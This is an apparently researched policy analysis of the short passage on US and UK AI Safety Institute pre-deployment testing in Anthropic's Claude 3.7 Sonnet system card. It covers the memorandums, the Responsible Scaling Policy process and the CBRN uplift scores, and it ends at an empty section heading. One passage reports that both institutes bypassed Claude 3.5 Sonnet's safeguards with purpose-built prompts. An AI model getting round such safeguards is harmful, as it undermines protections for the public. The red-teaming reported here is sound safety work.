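# Government Pre-Deployment Testing in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card

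## The model, the two institutes and their agreements with Anthropic

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a large language model that Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, released on 24 February 2025. Anthropic calls it a hybrid reasoning model, meaning it can answer immediately or first work through a problem in text that the user can read, up to a length the user sets. Anthropic published a 43-page system card with the model. A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests and its reasons for releasing the model. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* deals mostly with tests that Anthropic ran or commissioned. A short passage near the end covers pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body tests a model before the public can use it. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), both government bodies, ran these tests. Anthropic considered their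 analysis when it set the model's safety level.

### How Anthropic sets a safety level

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which is self-imposed and was first published in September 2023, bases the safeguards a model must have on its dangerous capabilities. The safeguards come in tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2. The RSP requires the next, stricter tier, ASL-3, once a model's dangerous capabilities reach levels called capability thresholds. Before releasing a new model, Anthropic must therefore determine whether it is still below those thresholds, in which case ASL-2 safeguards are enough. If it isn't, ASL-3 safeguards must be in place before release.

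The card lists three areas in which the RSP requires tests: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cybersecurity, and autonomous capabilities. For CBRN weapons, the concern is "uplift", how much further a person gets with the model's help than without it. Anthropic measured this partly through trials in which people attempted harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. For cybersecurity, Anthropic gave the model challenges that required breaking into a target system and retrieving a hidden string of text, and also tested it on three simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines each. Autonomous capabilities concern what a model can accomplish over a long task without someone directing each step.

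Anthropic follows a fixed process to decide a model's ASL. Its Frontier Red Team tests the model and writes a capabilities report, and a separate internal group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, writes a critique of the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, receive both documents and decide the ASL. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance, oversee the process. The first results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were hard to interpret, so the two teams went through several rounds of argument before the report was final.

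They concluded that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds, but Anthropic also reported some uplift in the CBRN trials and a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. Outside testers could supply evidence at several points in the process, and Anthropic consulted outside experts on the final results, but no government body had a vote at any stage.

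### The two institutes

UK AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a body the British government had set up earlier in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and his technology secretary Michelle Donelan launched it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It reported directly to the department's Secretary of State, according to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). (The government dissolved DSIT in July 2026 and moved the institute to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.)

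DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, explains why such a body was needed. Companies did most of the testing of their own most advanced systems, there was no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also require secret knowledge, such as knowledge about weapons, that only governments hold. DSIT therefore wanted a tester free of commercial pressure. But the paper limited the institute's authority. The institute would not be a regulator, declare any system "safe", or "hold responsibility for any release decisions".

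Three months later the institute described its own role in similar terms. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) calls the institute a "secondary check" on developers and says that the feedback it gives them carries no warranty of accuracy. Part of the reason is scientific. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* argues that the methods are too new for an outside test to certify that a system is safe, although such tests can still check a company's claims and find weaknesses it missed.

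The government elected in July 2024 had promised to go further. In an answer recorded on 15 January 2025, it repeated its intention to place binding requirements on the few companies building the most powerful models and to give the institute a permanent footing (UK Parliament, 2025). By the end of March, five weeks after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ministers were still refining their proposals (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). When asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, a minister talked about regulating AI at the point of use and gave no commitment (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In February 2025, therefore, UK AISI could access a company's unreleased model only if the company agreed, and it could not delay the release.

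On 14 February 2025, ten days before the card appeared, the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that it would concentrate on risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, called this a significant change in the British approach to AI safety, and other observers took it as a sign that the institute would not work on subjects such as algorithmic bias. The change probably mattered little for the tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because chemical, biological and cyber misuse had headed the institute's list since February 2024, and two of Anthropic's three risk areas largely overlap with these.

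The American institute was less settled. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023, just after the president's executive order on AI, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is a Department of Commerce agency that works on measurement and technical standards. The new institute was meant to develop tests and guidelines for advanced AI and had no role in licensing models. Its budget in March 2024 was $10 million, which observers thought small for a country with so many of the leading AI companies.

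President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. US AISI kept its name but had lost the order that prompted its creation, and it was unclear what the new administration wanted from it. The administration scrapped plans for the institute's staff to attend the AI Action Summit in Paris in February, where Vice President JD Vance said that "pro-growth AI policies" should come ahead of safety. The testing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet still went ahead, and Anthropic's card reported it later that month. In June 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and rewrote its mission. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that governments had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", but he kept the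 evaluation of commercial AI systems among the centre's tasks. The centre changed its name again in October 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### The agreements behind the tests

Neither institute could demand access to a model, so their access depended on what Anthropic had agreed to. The usual form of agreement was a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what two parties intend to do that typically has no legal force. Four such memorandums are connected with the tests, and they are easy to confuse.

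| Parties | Date | Subject | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US governments | 1 April 2024 | Cooperation between the two institutes | An official summary |
| US AISI and Anthropic | Announced 29 August 2024 | Access to models, joint research, feedback | NIST's announcement, without the text |
| UK AISI and Anthropic | Unknown | Pre-deployment testing, by Anthropic's account | Apparently nothing beyond the card's mention of it |
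| DSIT and Anthropic | 13 February 2025 | AI in public services | The full text |

These agreements followed a looser understanding reached at the Bletchley summit. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, nine companies including Anthropic accepted that government agencies would test their next models before and after deployment. Some months later, UK AISI described this more softly, saying the companies had agreed "to collaborate on safety evaluations". In April 2024 the institute had still not tested an Anthropic model before release, and Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, called pre-deployment testing a nice idea that was very difficult to implement.

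The first known case came two months later, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes Anthropic's statement that UK AISI tested the model before release and then passed its results to US AISI "as part of a Memorandum of Understanding". That phrase most naturally refers to the April agreement between the two governments. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the official summary of that agreement, describes a partnership between the institutes. Anthropic's statement is therefore poor evidence that the company itself had signed anything with the UK government by then.

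On 29 August 2024, NIST announced memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memorandums set up a framework for US AISI to receive "access to major new models" from each company before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to evaluate capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. US AISI planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart.

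FedScoop, which covers technology in the US government, judged that the agreements went deeper than the voluntary commitments 16 companies had already made to the Biden administration, because they allowed for actual review of models. They were still voluntary, and Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, calls the memorandums "non-legally binding". NIST's announcement does not specify how long before a release access begins, which version of the model the testers get, whether they may publish, or what happens if they find something alarming. The value of a test would largely depend on these details. The memorandum itself may settle some of them, but its text does not appear to be public.

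That autumn, the two institutes had what NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls a "limited period" of access to an improved version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran separate but complementary tests of its biological and cyber abilities, its skill at software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. They also compared its abilities with those of its predecessor and two OpenAI models. Anthropic had the findings before it released the model on 22 October.

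The institutes did not publish their findings until 19 November, when they released an overview and a longer technical report. The model solved 32.5 per cent of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, slightly fewer than the best of the comparison models. Both institutes were able to get round the version of the safeguards they tested, using prompts designed to defeat them. UK AISI withheld its biological findings, and NIST described the results as preliminary because time and resources were limited. The agreements could therefore lead to detailed public findings, but the published description of the American one includes no obligation to release them.

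The British agreement is much harder to identify. The card refers to "our voluntary Memorandums of Understanding", in the plural, and names both institutes, which implies that UK AISI had one of its own. This is almost certainly not the obvious candidate, the memorandum that Kyle and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed on 13 February 2025, eleven days before the release. That document, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), is mainly about using AI to improve how people in Britain find government information and services online, with further hopes for science, supply chains and start-ups. It states that it is voluntary and not legally binding, and it contains no provision for access to unreleased models.

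The memorandum mentions the institute once, saying that through "Anthropic's partnership with AI Security Institute" the company and the department "will continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. When Anthropic announced the deal, it also said it would "continue to work closely" with the institute. The word "continue" implies that some arrangement with UK AISI was in place before 13 February. Ministers have since also distinguished the memorandum from the institute's work. In an answer of March 2026, which Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces, the government cites the published memorandum for its dealings with Anthropic on public services and other industrial cooperation, and describes the institute's work on the company's models separately.

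Anthropic and UK AISI most likely had a separate testing memorandum that was older than the public-services one and never published. It may date from the first test in June 2024, or the two sides may have written it later to formalize an existing practice. "Memorandums" may also be a loose term for the American document and a British "partnership" that was never written up as a memorandum. The British government is unlikely to clarify this soon. In January 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the institute had received early access to the latest models from Anthropic and three other companies. According to Parallel Parliament, the minister replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on such matters, for commercial and security reasons.

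## What the card says about the government tests, and what it leaves out

Anthropic describes the government tests in section 7.4 of the card, "Third Party Assessments". The section is three sentences long and comes on page 41, after 18 pages on the tests that the RSP requires. A few lines in the earlier part on CBRN weapons are also relevant to what the institutes did.

### The three sentences of section 7.4

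In the first sentence, Anthropic says that US AISI and UK AISI tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before release, under voluntary memorandums of understanding, "across the domains outlined in our RSP framework". The phrase includes all three of the RSP's risk areas but doesn't show how thoroughly each was tested, which could mean an afternoon's work or several weeks. It also doesn't show whether both institutes tested everything or divided the work, with one taking biology and the other hacking, for example. The phrase may not be entirely literal either, because the CBRN domain includes radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic names a different government agency as its tester for those.

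The second sentence contains two claims. The milder one is that the testing "contributed to our understanding of the national security-relevant capabilities" of the model. Anthropic does not define these capabilities. Weapons and hacking clearly qualify, but autonomy is less clear, because Anthropic's main worry there is a model that could do the job of an entry-level AI researcher. The claim may therefore apply to only part of the testing.

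The stronger claim is that Anthropic "drew on this analysis to inform our ASL determination". If that is accurate, at least some findings reached the company before its executives settled on ASL-2, and so before 24 February 2025. The sentence does not describe the findings. Its wording is consistent with the institutes having confirmed Anthropic's own results, or with their having raised a concern that further work then resolved.

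In the third sentence, Anthropic says it gave a copy of its capabilities report to both institutes and to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, "for feedback". Anthropic does not claim that METR tested the model. Two of the autonomy tests in the card use tasks that METR designed, but Anthropic ran them itself. For one of these tests, it warns that its scores are not directly comparable with METR's because of differences in its computing setup.

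Anthropic does not say whether anyone replied or which version of the report it sent, although the report went through several rounds of revision. A reviewer could have influenced the outcome much more with an early draft than with the final text shortly before release. Anthropic also does not name the outside experts it consulted on the final results, so it is unclear whether they included people from the institutes or METR.

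The wording of section 7.4 has probably not changed since release, though the evidence is indirect. A copy of the card stored in June 2025 has no changelog. Anthropic (2025), the card for the next models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, has one that records changes as small as a corrected semicolon, but the company may have only started keeping changelogs then. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a forum post from the day of release, quotes the card's description of the ASL process in the same words as the June copy. This suggests that the ASL passage was not edited in between, but it is weak evidence about section 7.4.

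Section 7.4 uses the British institute's new name and the American institute's old one, so Anthropic most likely wrote or last edited it between the two renamings, in February and June 2025. Anthropic could still have edited it in the spring without announcing it.

### What the weapons sections add

In section 7.1, on CBRN weapons, Anthropic says that it withholds some thresholds and results from the public because they are sensitive, but shares "our complete assessment" with the outside experts who probe the model for weaknesses and with its "pre-deployment evaluation partners". These partners are probably the two institutes, although Anthropic does not name them there. If so, the institutes saw weapons results that the public cannot.

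Government reviewers would have learned still more from the capabilities report. Anthropic tested several snapshots, which are versions of the model saved at different points in training, and reported the highest score from any of them there. The public card mostly gives the final model's scores. A government reviewer could therefore compare Anthropic's most worrying numbers with the institute's own findings, which readers of the public card cannot do.

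The institutes have their largest role in Section 7.1.1, which covers chemical weapons in only two sentences. Anthropic says there that it runs no specific evaluations of chemical risk because it gives priority to biological risk, but that it has some protections in place and informs its views "via chemical risk analysis performed by the UK and US AISIs". That analysis is the only chemical assessment Anthropic identifies in the card, whereas the government tests for biology and hacking added to a large set of publicly described company tests.

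This analysis may not have been about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic writes in the present tense about how it forms its views, and does not tie the remark to a particular model. It could be referring to tests the institutes ran on this model's knowledge of chemical weapons in early 2025, to work on an earlier model, or to a general study of the threat. The claim in section 7.4 that the testing covered the RSP's domains supports the first possibility but does not prove it.

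Section 7.1.2 is about a third government body, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy. Since February 2024 it has had a formal partnership with Anthropic to evaluate the company's models for nuclear and radiological risks. Anthropic runs no tests of its own in this area and does not publish the NNSA's. To protect nuclear secrets, the NNSA gives Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance".

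This arrangement is separate from the institutes' tests. Although the NNSA's findings are secret, Anthropic tells readers what kind of information it receives. It does not do the same for the institutes, which may have given Anthropic full tables of scores, a short summary or a spoken briefing.

### What is missing

Anthropic also says more about private testing on an equally sensitive subject, biological weapons. It reports that experts from the consultancy Deloitte had three days to question both the standard model and a helpful-only version trained without refusals. They found Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes more accurate than its predecessor but still prone to errors that would have prevented real-world success. The card covers this in one short entry that reveals nothing dangerous. Section 7.4 gives none of these details for the government tests.

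The card does not specify when or for how long the institutes had access, or which version of the model they used. The version matters because Anthropic tested six snapshots: an early one with little fine-tuning, two helpful-only previews, two release candidates and the final model. It found that some did better on CBRN tasks and others on hacking or autonomy, so a result from one snapshot may not hold for another.

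Anthropic had this problem with its own trials, in which people tried to plan, with the model's help, how to acquire a biological weapon. It did not repeat these trials on the final model, but checked that the final model's scores on automated tests were in line with those of the snapshot used in the trials. The card mentions no such check for the institutes' tests. The institutes may well have worked with a preview, since outside testers need a model some time before release, but this is an inference.

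It is also unknown whether the institutes had a helpful-only model. If they had only the standard model, a low score could mean either that it lacked the knowledge or that it refused to answer, for example when asked about a pathogen. Anthropic used helpful-only versions, where it had them, in its own weapons tests to avoid this problem. Anthropic also does not say whether the institutes tested the model's extended thinking, the step-by-step reasoning that was its main new feature. In its own tests, Anthropic ran the model with this feature on and off wherever it could.

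Section 7.4 gives no methods or results. It does not list any tests, task counts, comparison models or scores, and it lacks even a rough verbal summary like the one Anthropic gives for Deloitte.

The card also leaves out whether the institutes or METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, and what any of the three wrote back about the capabilities report. Anthropic is fairly open, though, about the argument between its own two teams over how to read the early results.

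### The November 2024 report as a comparison

Three months earlier, the institutes' joint report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had shown how much they could publish. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), this was the first time the two had shared results from parallel tests of a model before release.

According to their report, US AISI and UK AISI staff first ran draft versions of the tests on a practice set of tasks. They checked the results by hand for faults that might have held the model back, adjusted the prompts and software to fix them, and then ran the full set. Many of the tests ran the model as an agent, giving it a goal and software tools such as a command line. The model proposed an action, the testers' software carried it out in a sealed-off environment, and the model received the result and chose its next action. This continued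 until the model succeeded or ran out of steps.

The table compares section 7.4 with the main contents of that report and of NIST's overview of it. The figures in brackets are for the best comparison model.

| | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (joint report) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (section 7.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | The RSP's domains, without detail |
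| Comparison models | Earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o | None |
| Methods | Question sets, agent tasks, probing by experts, attempts to defeat safeguards | None |
| Version | A pre-deployment version | Unknown |
| Cyber, US AISI | 32.5% of 40 public challenges (35%) | No score |
| Cyber, UK AISI | 36% of "apprentice"-level tasks (29%) | No score |
| AI development, US AISI | 57% average improvement (48%) | No score |

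The last score comes from tasks in which the model had to make another AI model better or faster. The scale ran from zero, for no improvement, to 100 per cent, for the most improvement human experts had achieved.

The two cyber scores show why readers need to know more than that a test took place. The upgraded model scored slightly behind its best rival on US AISI's challenges and ahead on UK AISI's. NIST warns that smaller differences like these may fall within the margin of error. US AISI and UK AISI add that they tuned their agent software mainly for the two Claude models, which could have favoured Claude in the comparison. They also spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so the results may understate what the model could do with more attempts.

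The biology results depended even more on method. US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without outside tools, the model scored well below human experts in every category except reading tables. When US AISI gave it bioinformatics software, it beat both the experts and the comparison models on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

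Anthropic ran four sections of the same benchmark on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including the one on DNA and protein sequences, but without search or bioinformatics tools. If US AISI repeated its November test, it would have had a measurement that the card lacks. A repeat is plausible because the November domains match the RSP's fairly well, with biology falling under CBRN and AI development under autonomy, but section 7.4 doesn't confirm that one took place.

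Safeguards are the clearest difference in scope. In November both institutes bypassed the safeguards they tested. US AISI used publicly available prompts, and UK AISI, according to NIST, added some privately developed ones. The domains in the RSP are dangerous capabilities, so tests of safeguards fall outside the description in section 7.4. Either the institutes did not test Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards, which would mean that the exercise covered less than it did in the autumn, or they did and Anthropic left it out.

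The November report also has gaps, so it would be unfair to hold the card to a standard that the institutes did not meet. It too omits the dates of access and UK AISI's biology findings, and it has no section on chemical weapons. US AISI and UK AISI tell readers not to treat the results as a sign that any system is safe or fit for release, and warn that an updated version of the model might perform differently.

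Secrecy can explain some of what section 7.4 omits, especially on chemical and biological weapons. It explains the rest less well. UK AISI published an overall cyber score even though 32 of its 47 challenges were privately developed. The names of the comparison models, the general methods and the fact that the testers had a pre-deployment version all appeared in November without evident harm.

### Whether results came later

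The lack of published results was not unusual on the day of release. The institutes had taken four weeks to publish in the autumn, and the same interval would have put a report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in late March 2025. No such report seems to have appeared then or since, though one of the institutes may have mentioned a result in passing in a broader publication.

In November 2024, US AISI and UK AISI said they planned more extensive evaluations after release, where their agreements with companies allowed it. A score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a later paper from either institute could therefore come from post-release testing. In that case, the testers would have had the finished model and probably more time, and Anthropic could not have used the result when it chose ASL-2 in February. The score would be evidence about the model, but not about what the institutes had told Anthropic before release.

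Anthropic's later summary gives less information than the card. On its Transparency Hub, a website with short reports on its models, Anthropic (2026) says it relied on "external partners" for the chemical, radiological and nuclear assessments of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The summary does not name either institute or mention their pre-deployment tests. Anthropic has since retired the model, so outside researchers can no longer obtain the missing information by running comparable tests.

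## What weight the tests could carry, and what Anthropic had promised

The institutes' findings on Claude 3.7 Sonnet are private, but the decision process they fed into is mostly public, and it limited how much the findings could affect the outcome. An outside tester can inform a company's decision, review it, or approve it. It informs the decision by supplying findings that the company weighs for itself. It reviews the decision by examining and commenting on the company's own evidence and reasoning, which it can do without running any tests. It has the power to approve the decision if the company cannot go ahead without its consent. By Anthropic's account, the institutes informed the choice of ASL-2. They may also have reviewed it, but they had no power to approve it.

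### The route to ASL-2

The RSP in force at the time was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October 2024. It requires Anthropic to show that a model is unlikely to reach a capability threshold, even after improvements that others could foreseeably make with widely available methods. If Anthropic cannot show this, it must treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold and apply ASL-3 safeguards. A government finding that merely weakened the case for ASL-2 could therefore, in principle, have changed the outcome.

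Under the RSP, findings from partner organizations and outside evaluators "should also be incorporated into the final assessment, when available". Anthropic did not have to seek a government test, but it was supposed to use the findings of any test it had. The words "when available" also seem to mean that late findings need not delay a release.

While Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and Alignment Stress Testing team argued over the capabilities report, the company kept collecting evidence, including "third-party expert red teaming and assessments". The institutes' findings were most likely part of this evidence and one of several inputs to the teams' debate.

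If the institutes received the report before the Frontier Red Team issued its final version, they could review it in time to affect that version. But the RSP generally gives outside feedback a weaker purpose: Anthropic asks experts for comments on the report and on the executives' conclusions "to inform future refinements to our methodology". Only on "high-stakes issues" will the executives "likely" ask for comments before they decide. Anthropic could therefore have received the institutes' and METR's comments after the release and still have followed its policy.

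The RSP required the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before release, along with the capabilities report and "any external feedback". If the institutes had objected in writing and in time, the board and the Trust should have seen the objection. Neither body had to vote on the decision.

### How close the scores were

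Outside evidence matters most when a company's own evidence is inconclusive, as some of Anthropic's was. The table lists the main scores relevant to ASL-3.

| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic's line |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a bioweapon, people with and without the model | About 2.1 times the unaided score | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times or more adds significant risk |
| Long virology task | 69.7% | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in |
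| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
| Virology questions with images | Above the human baseline | Expert level in every subfield |
| Hard software tasks | 9.65 of 42 on average | More than half |
| Removing near-duplicates from a data file | 4 of 30 attempts succeeded | 20% of attempts |

In the planning trial, two groups of participants had 12 hours over two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Both had basic internet resources, and one also had a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. Participants from Sepal AI, an outside company, averaged 24 per cent without the model and 50 per cent with it, and Anthropic's own employees averaged 27 and 57 per cent. In both cases, the average with the model was about 2.1 times the average without it. Sepal's participants would have reached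 the 2.8 limit with an assisted average of about 67 per cent, so there was a margin, though not a huge one.

Scores also varied considerably from person to person. Anthropic gives ranges of plus or minus 20 and 21 points for the assisted groups, and one employee scored 91 per cent. Anthropic had registered in advance that an average of 80 per cent in the assisted group would indicate ASL-3 capabilities, so one high score did not meet the threshold. It says even the best plan contained mistakes that would have caused it to fail in the real world.

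The comparison between 2.1 and 2.8 is also inexact. Anthropic derived the limit from a real attack scenario, in which hands-on skill, materials and persistence matter as well as a good plan. It applied the same limit to a written exercise as a precaution, and says it does not know how uplift in such an exercise translates to the real world.

The virology task left more doubt. Anthropic built it with Deloitte and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. The model had to complete 13 subtasks that together approximate acquiring a dangerous virus, designing the workflow and the laboratory protocols. It scored 69.7 per cent under the strictest scoring approach. That result was inconclusive by itself, falling in a middle range where Anthropic's own rule calls for further evaluation.

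Other biology tests had become less reassuring. The model beat the human baseline on the virology questions with images, as its predecessor had, and Anthropic does not say whether it reached expert level in every subfield. Anthropic also stopped treating LAB-Bench as a valid way to rule out ASL-3, because models now scored too well on it. The case for ASL-2 in biology therefore depended heavily on the errors the model still made, because Anthropic inferred from them that the model's total help was still limited.

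The autonomy results were clearer. The model solved 23 per cent of the hard software tasks, less than half of what the threshold required, although Anthropic describes the result on the data-file task as close to the threshold for that task.

Anthropic's card lists cybersecurity among the domains in which the RSP requires testing, but the RSP sets capability thresholds only for CBRN weapons and for AI research and development. It treats cyber operations as a capability under investigation, which can be tested either before or after release. Even a worrying government result on hacking would not have triggered ASL-3 automatically, though it could still have led Anthropic to add safeguards or restrict access.

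An outside check was more useful for Claude 3.7 Sonnet than it would have been for a model far below the thresholds, because Anthropic already thought its next model might well need ASL-3.

### What a government test could add

Government specialists could have helped most by judging whether a given error would stop a real attacker or only slow one down, since Anthropic's argument depended on that distinction. People with access to secret information about past weapons programmes can judge this better than most private graders. The institutes could contribute even more in chemistry, because Anthropic ran no specific tests of its own there.

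The government testers may also have known which capabilities Anthropic was looking for. Anthropic keeps a confidential list of the specific CBRN capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, and it says in the RSP that it plans to share the list with organizations such as the AI safety institutes. A tester with the list could test for those capabilities instead of testing biology in general.

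It is less clear how fully the institutes could draw out the model's abilities. In a general description dated November 2024, Anthropic says that outside evaluators use its models through an API, which lets software send requests to the model, with settings that prevent the storage of content. A government could then ask sensitive questions without the company keeping a record of them. But an API normally gives a tester less freedom than the developer has. Under the RSP, Anthropic's researchers are to assume that an attacker might steal the model, to test versions without safety training, and to do at least some basic retraining to draw out its abilities. If the institutes could not do the same, a low score from them would have been weaker evidence for ASL-2 than a low score from Anthropic. A high score would have been strong evidence against ASL-2 either way.

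None of this establishes that the tests changed anything. Anthropic's own reading of its results already supported ASL-2, so the decision alone doesn't show whether the institutes influenced it. To demonstrate an effect, Anthropic would have had to describe what its teams believed before and after they received the institutes' findings.

In explaining the CBRN decision, Anthropic cites the planning trials, the automated tests and the expert probing, but no result from either institute. It also sped up work on monitoring and on classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests, which it attributes to its evaluations in general. The government findings most likely agreed broadly with Anthropic's, because a serious disagreement would be hard to reconcile with its statement that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. But this is inferred from the lack of any reported disagreement,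 which is weak evidence when the company alone decides what to report.

### The promises on outside testing

Between July 2023 and October 2024, Anthropic made or joined several public statements on outside testing. Only one came close to requiring a government test, and none required anyone to publish a government's findings.

The first was the set of voluntary commitments that Anthropic and other companies made to the White House in July 2023. A second edition, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), followed that September for more companies. It includes a pledge to carry out "internal and external red-teaming", in which staff and outsiders deliberately try to make a model do harm, on models more powerful than the company's existing best. Anthropic signed the July edition, so the September wording is only a guide to its obligations. The pledge required outside testers but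 let the company choose them, and Deloitte's three days with Claude 3.7 Sonnet would probably have satisfied it. The commitments also asked companies to report publicly on the safety evaluations of major new models, within the limits of responsible disclosure. Anthropic's card does this at length for the company's own tests.

The Bletchley statement of November 2023 was the closest thing to a promise of government testing. Pinsent Masons describes it as acceptance of government tests before release, while UK AISI describes it only as an agreement "to collaborate". If it was acceptance of tests, Anthropic had to let a government test Claude 3.7 Sonnet before release, which it did. If it was only an agreement to collaborate, the extent and timing of each test were still open to negotiation. The companies are not known to have agreed to publication of the results.

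At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Anthropic joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Companies that join agree to consider outside evaluations where appropriate, including evaluations by their home governments, and to explain how outsiders take part in assessing their models, if they do. These qualifications leave the decision to test with the company. Anthropic's home government is the American one, so the British test went, if anything, beyond what the commitments required. The duty to explain bears on section 7.4, where three sentences name the testers and the general subject. That is a thin explanation but probably a sufficient one, because the commitments do not require companies to disclose a government's results.

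Anthropic's 2024 policy essay on third-party testing was more ambitious but less binding. In it, the company argued that outsiders should test the most powerful AI systems and that self-regulation would not be enough in the long run. Anthropic later summarized this work as "proposing a third-party testing regime". The proposal concerned rules that governments had yet to write, so it did not require a government test or publication for any particular model. It still gives a reason to expect more than the minimum. Anthropic argued for outside testing partly because it would give the public grounds for trust, and a test with private results does little for anyone except the company and the government involved.

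The RSP contained the most detailed promises, and Anthropic presents it as helping to satisfy both the White House and the Seoul commitments. Four of its provisions matter here:

- **Expert input.** Anthropic "will solicit input from external experts in relevant domains" while it develops and conducts its assessments. It "may" also do so before a final decision. The experts need not work for a government.
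- **Notice to the US government.** Anthropic will notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needs more than ASL-2 safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not, so this duty never arose, although US AISI had already tested the model.
- **Publication.** Anthropic will release summaries of its capabilities reports when it deploys a model, without sensitive details. This covers its own assessment and does not mention the findings of outside testers.
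- **Review of compliance.** About once a year, Anthropic will commission a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

A reviewer under the last provision could determine whether the capabilities report reached the right people in the right order, but judging whether ASL-2 was the correct answer would be outside the reviewer's task. Anthropic had tried a review of this kind itself before the October 2024 update. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* reports a small number of lapses, such as finishing one set of evaluations three days late.

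Anthropic kept the promises in these texts about outside testing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and arguably exceeded them by involving two governments. But the promises did not specify how long a government tester should have, which version of the model it should get, or what the public should learn afterwards, and these are the points on which section 7.4 is weakest.

### Anthropic's account of its own compliance

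Two months after the release, Anthropic described its practices to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which collects such reports from AI companies under a G7 code of conduct. One question in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) was whether and how the company uses independent outside expertise to assess risks. Anthropic answered by referring readers to its Transparency Hub.

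The Hub text dated November 2024 says that Anthropic works with UK AISI, US AISI and METR "to conduct additional testing and evaluation of our models". It lists this work among techniques the company "may employ", which describes a practice but does not promise a government test for each new model. A later version, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, says that the company "has worked with" these bodies, which reads more like a record of past work than a standing arrangement.

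In another answer to the OECD, Anthropic claims more than the card supports. The question was which kinds of information a company makes public, and the listed options included the results of evaluations for safety and security risks and of tests of whether a model is fit to leave development. Anthropic replied that "all of the information listed" is in its public documentation, and it linked to the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The card contains many results of each kind, so the reply is defensible as a statement about categories, but it is wrong as a statement about every test. By Anthropic's own account the card withholds some CBRN results, and it gives no results from the institutes.

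Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires outside review in only two cases. The first is when a risk report covers models that can automate AI research and its public version omits important information. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. Even then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision.

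## How observers judged the practice, and what later releases showed

### Reactions to the card

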